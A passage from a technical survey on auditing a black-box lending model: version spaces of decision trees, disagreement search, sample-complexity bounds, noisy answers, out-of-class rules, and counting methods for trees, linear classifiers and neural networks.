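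Such cases are common. An earlier method that treated these features as unrelated found 2,135 distinct rules for COMPAS, more than three times the 641 that McTavish and colleagues found when they accounted for the link. Their method still misses links between different measurements. For example, in their dataset of cell nuclei, two trees may differ only on nuclei with a large area and a small perimeter.

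When the solver finds a disagreement, the auditor can measure the size of the disagreement region by projecting the formula onto the variables for $x$ and counting the solutions. In the example, the region contains two of the eight inputs after six answers. If the hidden rule is one of the surviving trees and 1% of the population falls in the region, every surviving tree is wrong about at most 1% of the population.

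Sampling is an alternative when some applicants are more common than others. The auditor draws applicants at random and uses the solver to check whether the survivors disagree on each one. If the survivors agree on 299 applicants in a row, the auditor can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of the population, by the same calculation that gave 59 random checks for an error of 5%. These checks use no membership queries, and they work no matter how the auditor chose the earlier questions, as long as the sample is new.

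Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish *approximation uncertainty*, about which rule in the class is best, from *model uncertainty*, about whether the class is the right one. The search for a disagreement can remove all approximation uncertainty, but it does not affect model uncertainty because both trees in the formula come from the assumed class.

### When the size of the class does limit the error

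The number of candidates gives a direct limit on errors in one setting, where the auditor draws the applicants independently at random from the population and the hidden rule is in the class.

Take a tree that is wrong about more than a share $\epsilon$ of the population. It passes $m$ independent random checks with probability below $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\epsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such trees. The chance that any of them matches all the answers is therefore below $|H|e^{-\epsilon m}$. This is at most $\delta$ if

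$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

With at least $1-\delta$ confidence, every tree that survives $m$ random questions is then wrong about at most a share $\epsilon$ of the population.

For 20 features and depth four, the class has $20^{15} \cdot 2^{16}$ trees, or about $2 \times 10^{24}$. The natural logarithm of that count is $15\ln 20 + 16\ln 2 \approx 56.0$. At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3.0, so the auditor needs $(56.0 + 3.0)/0.01$, or about 5,900, queries for an error of at most 1%. That is less than 0.6% of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. One more level of depth roughly doubles the number of queries to 11,800, while doubling the number of features raises it only to about 6,900.

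Counting rules instead of trees makes little difference here. If 1,000 trees represented each rule, counting rules would divide $|H|$ by 1,000 and reduce the number of queries the auditor needs by $\ln(1000)/0.01$, or about 690.

The bound covers every surviving tree, so it holds however the auditor finds one. *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (Haussler, 1986) makes this point for rules such as "red and of size 5 to 12". It replaces the number of rules with the *Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. This also works for classes with infinitely many rules, such as trees that compare an income with any possible threshold. *Occam's razor* (1987) uses the idea to show that a fast method for finding a nearly smallest rule that fits any set of observations is enough for efficient learning in Valiant's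 sense.

Most of the 5,900 queries are needed because the auditor chooses a tree after seeing the answers. If the auditor picks the tree beforehand, 299 random checks are enough for the same error and confidence. It can therefore take fewer queries to find a candidate with well-chosen questions and then test it on 299 fresh random applicants.

### Why the bound fails for chosen questions

The factor $(1-\epsilon)^m$ is valid only because each random applicant exposes a bad tree with probability greater than $\epsilon$. An auditor who chooses the applicants may never pick one that the tree gets wrong.

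Suppose the auditor asks about 10,000 different applicants without a steady income, well over 5,900 questions, and the model refuses them all. The rules "refuse everyone" and "approve everyone with a steady income" both fit these answers but disagree about half of all possible applicants. A textbook chapter also called *Occam's Razor* therefore assumes that the data are drawn at random when it proves that short rules which fit the data predict well.

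SAMCAL would not select such a one-sided set of questions, because applicants with an income would soon split the surviving trees more evenly. But its questions aren't a random sample either, because it uses the earlier answers to pick each question that splits the surviving trees unusually evenly. Such questions may well locate the rule faster than random ones would, but the auditor can't put their number into the formula and has to rely on the search for disagreements instead.

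The mellow approach saves queries by skipping applicants whose labels already follow from the answers. Asking about them would not eliminate any tree, so the same trees survive as if the auditor had asked about everyone in the sample. If the auditor draws the sample at random, the guarantee for 5,900 random applicants still applies.

How many queries this saves depends on the class of rules. If the rule is a single credit-score cut-off, and the cut-off and the scores are spread evenly, the applicant in position $i$ is in dispute with probability $2/(i+1)$. An auditor who draws 5,900 applicants would have to ask about only 17 of them on average. For other classes, such as the rules that approve at most one profile, almost every applicant may stay in dispute.

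Drawing queries from real cases also keeps them meaningful. Freund and colleagues recall an earlier attempt to train a network on handwritten characters using queries the algorithm constructed itself. Many of the images were blends of characters that contained nothing recognizable.

### What shrinkage reveals about error

The error is also linked, on average, to the size of the version space. Suppose the hidden tree is drawn at random from the class and the auditor knows each tree's probability. Let $p$ be the share of the surviving trees, weighted by probability, that approve the next applicant.

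If the auditor guesses an applicant's label by picking a survivor at random and using its label, the guess is wrong with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is also the expected share of survivors that the model's answer would eliminate.

Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, build a theory of learning on this connection. They also compare it with the best possible guess, a majority vote of the survivors, and with the entropy $H(p)$ of the answer in bits:

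$$\min(p, 1-p) \;\le\; 2p(1-p) \;\le\; \tfrac12 H(p).$$

The left side is the error of the majority vote. When eight of the nine trees refuse applicant 010, the vote has an 11% chance of being wrong, a surviving tree picked at random has a 20% chance, and half the entropy is 0.25. These percentages are averages over all the trees the lender might have been using. In Huang and Jin's example, the lender was using the ninth tree, which accepts 010, so the vote would have been wrong about that applicant. It would also have been wrong about 110.

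The equality also explains why steady halving is no sign of progress. If a question is expected to eliminate half of the survivors, the auditor can predict its answer no better than by tossing a coin. In the seven-question run, the shares eliminated by the answers add up to 3.7, so an auditor who guessed each label using a random survivor would have been wrong on 3.7 of the seven questions on average. That is slightly worse than the 3.5 errors expected from coin tossing, even though the count fell from 432 to 1.

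The auditor should look for a decline in the share of surviving hypotheses that each random query eliminates, because that decline is a sign of learning. If the answer for a random member of the population is expected to eliminate only 1% of the survivors, then a survivor chosen at random has an expected error of 1% on the population.

The total number of wrong guesses is limited too, because the information from successive answers adds up to at most $\log_2|H|$ bits. For 20 features and depth four, that is 80.8 bits. The auditor would make at most half that many wrong guesses on average, about 40, however many applicants there are. Haussler and colleagues also prove that the average information from a random question never rises as answers accumulate. The guess about applicant number $m$ is therefore wrong with probability at most $40.4/m$, which falls to 1% at around 4,000 applicants. This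 is close to the 5,900 from the earlier bound, but that one holds with 95% confidence for whichever tree is hidden, while this one averages over hidden trees.

No lender picks a tree at random from the auditor's list, so the weights are bound to be wrong. Even so, inequalities from Haussler and colleagues imply that if the hidden rule has weight $w$, guessing with random survivors produces at most $\ln(1/w)$ errors on average. With equal weights on all the trees, this bound is at most 56 for any hidden tree in the 20-feature class. Among the 432 small trees, it is 2.2 for "refuse everyone" and 6.1 for a rule that only one tree represents.

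Freund and colleagues base a complete procedure on random survivors, called *query by committee*. For each random applicant, the auditor picks two survivors at random and asks the model only if they disagree, which again has probability $2p(1-p)$. The procedure stops after a long enough run of agreements. After $n$ queries, the required length is

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{\pi^2(n+1)^2}{3\delta}.$$

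After 50 queries, with $\epsilon = 1\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the two survivors have to agree on about 1,200 applicants in a row. That is more than the 299 solver checks, but this method doesn't require a proof that all the survivors agree, so it can stop while rare disagreements remain. However, its guarantee depends on the weights. If eight trees share one rule and only one tree has the hidden rule, both committee members come from the eight 79% of the time. They then agree on every applicant, including those they both get wrong.

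## What is the certificate worth if the model is outside the assumed class?

A certificate from a search for disagreements depends on the assumption that the lender's rule is in the class. If it isn't, the certificate can be wrong even if the search succeeds.

In Huang and Jin's seven-question example, the hidden rule approves applicants with savings if they have an income, and applicants without savings if they are over forty. Suppose the lender makes one exception and refuses applicant 110, who has an income, is over forty and has no savings. A tree that includes this exception needs a third test on one path, so the lender's rule isn't in the class of depth-two trees.

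The learner never asked about applicant 110 in the original run. Under the new rule, it therefore asks the same seven questions and gets the same seven answers, and the count again falls from 432 to 1. The auditor reports the surviving tree, which approves 110, but the lender refuses this applicant.

The certified rule also depends on how the learner breaks ties. After six answers, nine trees remain, and querying either 010 or 110 would split them eight to one. The tool queried 010. If it had queried 110, the refusal would have left the eight trees that express "income and savings". The tool would have found no disagreement among them and certified that rule, which is wrong about 010. Two careful audits of the same lender could certify different rules that are both wrong.

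The auditor can infer the eighth label because no two rules in the class differ on just one profile. Each leaf of a depth-two tree over three features receives an even number of the eight profiles, so the tree always approves an even number. The lender with the exception approves three. In general, two trees of depth $d$ that aren't equivalent disagree on at least a $1/2^d$ share of all possible inputs. (We can write each tree as a polynomial modulo 2 with at most $d$ features in any term. The sum of two such polynomials, unless it is zero everywhere, equals 1 on at least that share of inputs.) A rule outside the class can differ from a tree on a smaller share.

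For each question skipped, the auditor infers a label from the assumed class instead of getting it from the model. In Huang and Jin's largest run, the auditor inferred the last six labels this way, and only the class assumption ruled out the 63 other rules that fit the answers. Skipping each further question would roughly double the number of such rules.

### What an empty version space proves

If the auditor asks about the eighth applicant anyway, no tree survives, which shows that the model is outside the assumed class or that an answer was wrong. A rebuilt version of the tool needs a separate test for this case. Huang and Jin's printed algorithm stops when the count is at most one and labels the result a unique hypothesis, so a count of zero would look like a success.

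A version space that isn't empty proves much less than an empty one. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) studies a learner that looks for a formula about the order of events, such as "every pickup is followed by a delivery". A simulated user labels sequences of events and can give hints that narrow the class of formulas. The learner widens the class again only if no formula in it fits the labels.

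Without hints, the learner found a correct formula in all 100 runs on unrestricted sequences. It succeeded in 74 when the user named the wrong type of requirement, and in 58 when the user stated a specific requirement that was false. In the failed runs, some wrong formula in the narrowed class fit every label, so the learner never widened its search. But when it used the wrong type only to decide which formulas to compare first, it succeeded in all 100 runs. An auditor who suspects that a lender uses only a few features could likewise use that suspicion to order the candidates without excluding any.

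The auditor can also repeat the search for disagreements using a larger class. The solver looks for a depth-two tree and a depth-three tree that both fit every answer but label some applicant differently. In the example, it would return applicant 110, and one more question, about that applicant, would expose the exception. If the solver finds no such pair, the certificate also covers depth-three trees without any more questions.

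Software testers face a similar problem in *conformance testing*, which checks whether a black-box program behaves like a specified finite-state machine. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains that no finite set of tests is enough by itself, because a program can behave correctly for as many steps as the longest test and then go wrong. Testers therefore assume a *fault domain*, a set of machines that the program might be, and call a set of tests complete if it detects every faulty machine in the fault domain.

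The usual fault domain contains all machines with at most $m$ states. Vaandrager and Melse object that a tester who can't see the code has no sensible way to choose a small $m$, since one extra yes/no variable in the code can double the number of states. But the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states allowed.

They propose a fault domain that limits how far away the extra states are instead of how many there are. The tester assumes that every state can be reached by an input sequence from a known list, followed by at most $k$ more inputs. Such a domain includes machines whose number of extra states grows exponentially with $k$. They also prove that two established methods for generating tests are complete for this domain, so those methods guarantee more than was previously known. Three other well-known methods don't always produce tests that are complete for it.

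The new guarantee still depends on an assumption. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), which extends the idea to more general machines, gives an example of such a domain that leaves out some machines with at most four states. The tester has to judge which assumption is more plausible.

One can also test the assumption about the class directly. *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations* (2019) gives a randomized method that distinguishes trees with at most $s$ leaves from rules that differ from every such tree on more than a share $\epsilon$ of inputs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs about $s/\epsilon$ queries when all inputs are equally likely and $s^2/\epsilon$ for an arbitrary distribution. The method in *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree* (2021) also runs fast, but it is only guaranteed to reject rules that are far from much larger trees. Neither method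 is guaranteed to reject a rule that matches a small tree on all but one input, which with 20 binary features is one input in 1,048,576.

### Certificates for image classifiers

Khanzadeh and colleagues measured how often such certificates fail by auditing neural networks and then checking each certificate against every question it covered.

Each image shows three handwritten digits in colours between green and red. The first digit is a pointer that selects the left one of the other two digits if it is below five, and the right one otherwise. The network has to decide whether the selected digit is five or more, which the paper calls large. In the images the auditor sees at the start, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish, so a network that uses colour gives the same answers as one that uses shape.

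The hypotheses are *causal abstractions*, simple models of how the network reaches its answer. Each digit has a *percept*, a number between −1 and 1 that represents how the network reads it, and the sign of the pointer's percept determines which other percept the network uses. The auditor doesn't know how the percepts depend on shape and colour. A hypothesis consists of 72 percept values, and after 3,000 observed images, 69 of them are still either unconstrained or only bounded. These values are real numbers, so the version space is infinite and can't be measured by counting hypotheses.

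The auditor learns more by editing an image. Each edit has a weight. Recolouring a digit has a weight equal to the change in hue, on a scale from 0 to 1, and swapping it for a digit of the other size has a weight of 1. For each possible edit, the auditor finds the highest and lowest outputs that any surviving hypothesis predicts by solving two *mixed-integer linear programs*, optimization problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the two outputs differ by more than 0.05, the edit separates the survivors, and the auditor can run the edited image through the network and discard the hypotheses that predicted a different output. The audit stops when no edit within a weight limit separates the survivors. If the true abstraction was in the version space at the start, every survivor's output is then within 0.05 of the network's for all edits within that limit.

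With a cost limit of 0.5, the audits used an average of 13.6 of the roughly 212 allowed edits per image. The average total cost of an audit was 4.0, compared with 33.9 when edits were chosen at random with the same stopping test. In all 1,728 runs in which the true abstraction was in the class, the certificate was correct on every allowed question.

The truth was missing from the class for 4% of the images, because the auditor had estimated the range of each percept from other digits and some handwriting fell outside it. Of the certificates for these images, 12% were wrong. So a slightly wrong class was usually harmless here, but the auditor couldn't tell from the run which certificates were wrong.

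Three more networks had a larger mismatch built in. Their pointer percept encodes the pointer's colour, but they select the digit using a separate reading of the pointer and do not use the percept. Certificates about image edits were all correct, because the class includes a hypothesis that behaves the same way under those edits. Khanzadeh and colleagues then let the auditor also set the pointer's percept directly. Under every candidate hypothesis, this can change which digit the network uses, but in these networks it has no effect.

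With a cost limit of 1, 97% of these runs ended with a wrong certificate. The auditor asks only questions on which the candidates disagree, and all the candidates agreed about what the percept does. The auditor in the loan example skipped 110 for the same reason.

Twenty random interventions after the audit refuted 69% of the wrong certificates, roughly as expected if the survivors were wrong on 6% of the allowed interventions. At that rate, it would take about 50 checks to catch 95% of the wrong certificates. In a simpler version of the experiment with yes/no percepts and a cost limit of 2, all the certificates for such networks were wrong, and twenty checks refuted 93% of them.

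An auditor who chose every intervention at random would have discovered the problem during the audit in 97% of runs. But for networks that do fit the class, choosing at random took about 48 times as many interventions as looking for disagreements. Looking for disagreements first and then adding a few dozen random checks takes far fewer interventions than choosing them all at random.

The experiment is good evidence about how certificates succeed and fail, but it isn't a black-box audit of a deployed network. Unlike an outsider who sees only labels, the auditor had 3,000 observations that included the percepts themselves and worked with networks designed to have one unit for each percept.

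### A check that needs no class

Random checks can also put a limit on the error of a candidate that the auditor fixed beforehand, as in the earlier examples with 59 and 299 checks. In general, a candidate that is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of the population passes $m$ checks with probability at most $e^{-\epsilon m}$. So if it passes them all, the auditor can state with confidence $1-\delta$ that

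$$\epsilon \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

For 300 checks and 95% confidence, the limit is $3.0/300$, or 1%. Roy and Huang prove the same bound for their formulas. The bound doesn't assume a hypothesis class, so it holds for the lender with the exception and for a neural network.

Assuming a class lets the auditor conclude more from the same checks. Suppose a candidate tree of depth four passes 47 checks on inputs drawn uniformly from all possible ones. Without an assumed class, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the tree's error is at most 6.4%. If the hidden rule is also a tree of depth four, any wrong candidate would disagree with it on at least 1/16 of the inputs and would fail at least one of the 47 checks with at least 95% probability. The auditor can then conclude with the same confidence that the error is zero.

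A failed check shows that the candidate is not exactly right, but it may still be useful. With one failure in 300 checks, its error is at most about 1.6% at 95% confidence. If the auditor uses the failure to repair the candidate, the repaired version needs a fresh sample. To allow for ten attempts, the auditor can set $\delta = 0.5\%$ for each, which requires 530 checks per attempt to bound the error at 1%.

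All of these limits are averages over the population, so they can miss rare errors. Roy and Huang also ran a version of their learner that uses less computation because it compares its formula with only three rivals per round, but it sometimes stops too early. It returned a wrong formula in 44 runs on unrestricted sequences, and 60 random tests caught every one. In simulated environments, such as a small taxi world, it returned a wrong formula in 135 runs, and 300 random tests caught only 21. The wrong formulas that passed the tests disagreed with the correct one on at most an estimated 0.2% of random sequences, so the 1% limit was still correct.

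A small average error is not enough for someone worried about deliberate attacks. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) ask whether an auditor can estimate how often a small change to an input would produce a wrong label. For rules that approve a single point in the plane, no fixed number of queries is enough, because the approved point can always be one the auditor hasn't queried.

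The sample also has to come from the population the rule will be applied to. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) notes that a candidate can match the hidden rule on every input the sampling distribution can produce and differ elsewhere. If the auditor draws from last year's applicants and none of them resembled 110, the checks will never reveal the lender's exception, but it will affect the first such person who applies.

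Finally, the model has to stay the same. If the company replaces it after 150 of the 300 checks, the auditor can bound the candidate's error at 2% for each version, again with 95% confidence. These checks don't bound the candidate's error for the next version.

### Wrong and randomized answers

Wrong answers can also make a certificate false, even when the class is right. Suppose the sixth answer in the original seven-question example is wrong, so the model appears to refuse 101. That error eliminates the hidden tree and leaves the eight trees for "income and over forty". These trees agree about every applicant, so the auditor certifies a rule that is wrong about 010 and 101.

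If the errors are independent, we can calculate how much repetition the auditor needs. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability $\nu < 1/2$, and the auditor repeats each of $L$ questions $r$ times and takes the majority. By Hoeffding's inequality, all the majorities are correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$r \ge \frac{2\ln(L/\delta)}{(1-2\nu)^2}.$$

For seven questions, a 10% error rate and 95% confidence, this means asking each question 16 times, for a total of 112 queries instead of seven. At a 40% error rate, each question has to be asked about 250 times.

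*Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) extends its results to independent errors of this kind. The paper is mainly about a developer who sends each request to one of several versions of a system at random, as companies routinely do in A/B tests. An auditor of such a system faces a different problem, because there is no single hidden rule. If a lender sends 55% of applications to one rule and 45% to another, a majority vote over nearly 1,000 repetitions of each of the seven questions recovers the more common rule but hides the existence of the other. The auditor would do better to report how often the lender approves each kind of applicant.

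Permanent errors need a different remedy. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) studies a fixed set of inputs with permanently wrong labels and notes that exact learning is impossible without some restriction on that set. In the loan example, one wrong label is enough to prevent exact learning. The hidden rule and "income and savings" differ only on 010 and 110. If the answer about 110 is wrong, each rule contradicts one of the eight answers, so the auditor can't choose between them even after querying every input.

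The lender with the exception also gives those eight answers. From outside, a permanently wrong answer looks the same as an exception in the rule. Bshouty describes a convention for permanent errors under which a learner succeeds if its rule is correct on all inputs except the ones with wrong answers. This makes sense if the errors come from a faulty measurement, but less sense for an audit in which customers receive the same "wrong" answers, because those answers are part of how the lender treats people.

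An auditor can allow for wrong answers by keeping in the version space every tree that contradicts at most $k$ answers. In the logical formula, each answer gets a switch that turns off its label clauses, and extra clauses allow at most $k$ switches to be on. The auditor must then project the count onto the variables that describe the tree, since several switch settings can fit the same tree. Tolerating wrong answers works better in larger input spaces. Two different rules from trees of depth four over 20 features disagree on at least 65,536 inputs, so the true rule remains the closest one to the full set of answers if fewer than 32,768 of them are permanently wrong. But the auditor has to choose $k$ without knowing how many answers are wrong, and eliminating trees takes more queries when $k$ is larger.

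Other methods also keep some candidates that don't fit perfectly. The learner in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) keeps a larger set of candidates so that it never eliminates the best approximation to the truth. Khanzadeh and colleagues keep every hypothesis that explains noisy observations within a small margin of the best one. If the noise is independent and its rate is known, they can set this margin so that the true hypothesis survives with a chosen probability. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) shows how to learn decision trees when each input's label has an independent chance of being permanently flipped. Such errors tend to cancel out in averages over many inputs, but errors that a company places deliberately don't.

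Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, don't assume that any tree is exactly right. Their learner returns a tree that makes at most $1+\epsilon$ times as many errors as the best tree on a fixed pool of cases. If the version space no longer shrinks quickly, that is evidence that even the best tree makes mistakes, and the learner uses it to calculate a lower bound on that tree's error.

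Their bound on the number of queries grows only with powers of $\ln n$ for a pool of $n$ cases, if no path tests the same feature twice and the cases form a regular grid. But one of its factors is $(\ln n)^{2d+2}$, which is about 1.3 billion for trees of depth $d = 3$ and a million cases, so the bound doesn't guarantee fewer queries there than asking about every case in the pool.

Noise also affects the random checks at the end of an audit. If 1% of the model's answers are wrong at random, a candidate that matches the underlying rule will still fail at least one of 300 checks about 95% of the time. With a noisy model, the auditor should count the disagreements and report an estimated disagreement rate instead of rejecting the candidate at the first one.

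## Is a SAT encoding what decides whether a class can be counted?

An auditor who doubts that a lender uses a small tree may want to start from a larger class, perhaps one that includes neural networks. Huang and Jin begin by writing their class as a logical formula, but such a SAT encoding is neither sufficient nor necessary for counting a class. Some classes have an encoding that no existing program can count, and an auditor can count small trees faster without a formula.

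### Easy to satisfy, hard to count

Setting every variable to true satisfies any formula whose clauses each join two variables with OR and contain no negations, such as $(a \lor b) \land (b \lor c)$. Finding one solution therefore takes no search, but counting them all takes more work. In this example, if $b$ is true, $a$ and $c$ can have any values, which gives four solutions. If $b$ is false, both must be true, which gives one more, for a total of five. The count is easy here because $b$ is the only link between the two clauses. When hundreds of variables share clauses, fixing one variable may not separate the rest, and in general the counting problem is #P-complete, as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of any formula.

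Estimating the count can be just as hard. Suppose we replace each variable with a block of $k$ copies, and each clause with clauses that link every copy of one variable to every copy of the other. If any copy in a block is false, all the blocks linked to it must be entirely true. A block with at least one false copy has $2^k-1$ possible settings, so each choice of $s$ blocks that can contain false copies together contributes $(2^k-1)^s$ solutions. For large $k$, the largest possible $s$ dominates the total, so even a rough estimate is enough to work out how many of the original variables can be false at once. This amounts to finding the smallest set of points that touches every link in a network. Koch, Strassle and Tan used the same problem to show that small trees are hard to find.

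Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, assume a counting version of the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a 1990 conjecture, and show that counting the solutions of formulas with two-variable clauses is then nearly as hard as counting those of general formulas. Under this assumption, no algorithm can count the solutions of such a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses in time $2^{O((n+m)^{1-\varepsilon})}$, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$.

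They needed this older conjecture because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had just disproved a stronger one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026. Under that hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3SAT (SAT with at most three literals per clause) grows exponentially with the number of variables. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and OpenAI's algorithm also count the solutions. Both run in time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, where the exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$.

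This doesn't help an auditor, because the gain appears only for impossibly large formulas. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved the algorithm and calculated the size at which it would overtake the best earlier methods. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, it would do so at about $2^{420}$ clauses, while the observable universe contains about $2^{266}$ atoms. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

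Huang and Jin report that the SAMCAL software can handle about 10,000 clauses and just over 1,000 variables. That is the size of the largest formula they tried, for trees of depth four over five features, not a measured limit. Size is only a rough guide to difficulty. The solutions to a million two-variable clauses with no variables in common are trivial to count, since each clause has three solutions and the total is $3^{1{,}000{,}000}$.

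### Counting trees one subtree at a time

A tree consists of a root test and two smaller trees, and each answer concerns only the subtree that the applicant reaches. Once we choose the root test, we can therefore count the possible left and right subtrees separately and multiply. Let $D$ be the set of answered applicants who reach a node, and let $r$ be the number of levels of tests still to come. The number of subtrees that fit their labels is

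$$N(D, r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} N(D_{i}, r-1)\cdot N(D_{\neg i}, r-1),$$

where $D_i$ contains the applicants in $D$ who have feature $i$ and $D_{\neg i}$ contains the rest. At a leaf, $N(D, 0)$ is 2 if no answered applicant arrives, 1 if all those who arrive have the same label, and 0 if their labels differ.

After four answers in the seven-question example, the model has refused 000, 001 and 011 and approved 111. If the root tests income, only 111 goes left, which allows six left subtrees, as in the earlier count of 72 trees. The three refused applicants go right. Testing income again keeps them together and leaves one label free, so it allows two subtrees. Testing age or savings splits them and fixes both labels, so each allows one. An income root therefore has $6 \times 4 = 24$ trees. The same steps give 6 trees for a savings root and 5 for an age root. The total is 35, which matches SAMCAL's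 count.

This method, called *dynamic programming*, is fast because the same subproblems recur. Testing income and then age selects the same applicants as testing age and then income, so a program can store the result and reuse it. Trees of depth four over 20 features have at most about 98,000 subproblems, although the class has $2 \times 10^{24}$ trees. SAMCAL's largest class has about 400. A laptop could solve these and get an exact count in a fraction of a second, while each estimate in SAMCAL's slowest round took at least a minute on average.

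*Algebraic Model Counting for Global Analysis of Optimal Decision Trees* (Arimura, 2026) develops this approach into a general framework. The number of trees is doubly exponential in the depth $\Delta$, but the algorithm runs in time $O^*(n^{O(\Delta)})$ for $n$ features, where $O^*$ leaves out polynomial factors. The algorithm works in any *semiring*, a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow the usual rules but don't have to allow subtraction. For example, if each leaf holds its number of errors, we can replace addition with taking the minimum and multiplication with ordinary addition. The same algorithm then finds the fewest errors any tree makes.

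Other substitutions answer questions that came up earlier for an auditor:

- **Wrong answers.** The program can store a list instead of one number, with the number of subtrees that make no errors, one error, two errors and so on. A leaf that receives three refusals and one approval has one labelling with one error and one with three. Combining the lists for the left and right subtrees gives the number of trees that contradict at most $k$ answers, with no extra variables for switching answers off.
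- **Fairness gaps.** On a fixed pool of applicants, each leaf that approves adds a known amount to the difference between two groups' approval rates. If the program takes the largest sum over all tests instead of the total, it finds the largest gap of any surviving tree, and a second pass finds the smallest. The difference is Yan and Zhang's property diameter. For the 35 trees above, the gap between applicants over forty and the rest ranges from 0 to 0.5.
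- **Random survivors.** To draw one of the 35 trees at random, the program picks income as the root test with probability 24/35, savings with 6/35 and age with 5/35, then does the same within each subtree.

The last of these makes it practical to score questions by sampling. With 20 features, checking 1,000 sampled trees on every input takes about a billion label look-ups, which a desktop computer can do in minutes.

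The method also extends to features such as income in dollars, where a test compares the value with a threshold. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) lists all the trees that do nearly as well as the best one on a dataset, without first reducing each feature to a few yes/no questions. It stores each subproblem once, indexed by the examples that reach the node and the remaining depth. It avoids trying thousands of thresholds because moving a threshold past one example changes the error count by at most one. If the best tree with a given threshold makes ten more errors than allowed, every tree with a threshold fewer than ten examples away also makes too many.

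Running time still grows quickly with depth, and the program counts trees, so it counts the same rule once for each tree that expresses it. But the classes SAMCAL was built for can be counted without a SAT encoding.

### Diagrams, sums and volumes

*Decision diagrams* offer another way to count solutions without listing them. A diagram is like a decision tree that always tests its variables in the same order and stores identical subtrees only once. A program counts solutions by starting at the end points and adding up the counts of each node's two branches. For example, the class of rules that approve at most one of 1,024 profiles can be represented with one variable for each profile's label. At any stage the diagram only has to record whether a profile has already been approved, so it has about two nodes per variable. One pass through these roughly 2,000 nodes gives the count of 1,025. Some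 other classes have no small diagram under any variable order.

*A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026) counts the truth tables that fit partial information. Each entry is $+1$ or $-1$, and the information consists of differences between the sums of the two halves of a block of entries. In a block of four, each half sums to $-2$ in one way, 0 in two ways and $+2$ in one way. If the left half exceeds the right by 2, the sums are either 2 and 0 or 0 and $-2$, so $1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 1 = 4$ of the 16 possible tables survive. Counting is #P-complete for arbitrary blocks, but any two blocks in this problem are either nested or disjoint, so a program can work upwards from the smallest ones, tracking only their sums.

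For linear classifiers with real-valued weights, there are infinitely many candidates, so the auditor has to measure their volume instead of counting them. Suppose a lender approves an applicant with features $x$ when the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ is positive. Each approval then requires $w \cdot x > 0$, and each refusal requires $w \cdot x \le 0$. Each answer restricts the weights to one side of a flat boundary, so the surviving weights form a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Only the direction of $w$ affects the decisions, so with two features the candidates can be drawn as points on a circle. The first answer leaves half of the circle, and a second query whose feature vector is perpendicular to the first leaves a quarter.

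The exact volume is #P-hard to compute when there are many features, but random walks can estimate it in polynomial time. The program limits the weights to a large ball and finds a small ball inside the region. It then enlarges the small ball in steps, each of which at most doubles the volume of the part of the region inside it. At each step, the program samples random points in the larger part to estimate the fraction that lies in the previous part. It multiplies these fractions and divides the small ball's volume, which is easy to calculate, by the product to estimate the volume of the whole region.

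This method requires the weights that fit the answers to form a convex set, which they don't for neural networks. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the rule the network computes. Halfway between the original and swapped weights, the two neurons have identical weights, and the network usually computes a different rule that may contradict the answers.

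### Counting inputs or counting networks

Researchers do use model counting on neural networks, but usually to count inputs rather than surviving hypotheses. To see the difference, suppose a lender's model is a single neuron that adds a weight of $+1$ or $-1$ for each feature an applicant has, and approves if the total is at least 1.

If we know that the weights are $+1$ for income, $+1$ for age and $-1$ for savings, we can count the profiles that the model approves. There are four: 100, 010, 110 and 111. If we don't know the weights but know that the model approved 110, we can count the weight settings that fit. Income and age must both have weight $+1$ and savings can have either weight, so two of the eight settings remain. The arithmetic is the same, but the first count treats the inputs as variables and the weights as constants. Only the second count, which does the reverse, measures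 what an outsider still doesn't know about the rule.

Teodora Baluta and colleagues counted inputs of this kind in 2019 for binarized networks. Yang and colleagues, whose certified counter came up earlier, work on the same problem. They take a network with known weights and an input that it classifies, and count how many inputs within a few flipped bits get a different label. They count such inputs because almost every trained network has some, so proving that one exists says little. Translating a network into clauses produces very large formulas, with millions of variables and clauses for only a few hundred neurons. They therefore gave the solver a built-in rule for neurons, so that each neuron is one constraint of the form

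$$y \leftrightarrow \sum_i w_i x_i + b \ge 0.$$

Trees allow the same kind of count. *A Study of the Learnability of Relational Properties* (2019) translates a trained decision tree into clauses and counts the inputs on which the tree disagrees with a known specification or with another tree. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) uses decision diagrams with numbers at their end points to count inputs of known ensembles, and tests the method on models with 10 to 100 trees.

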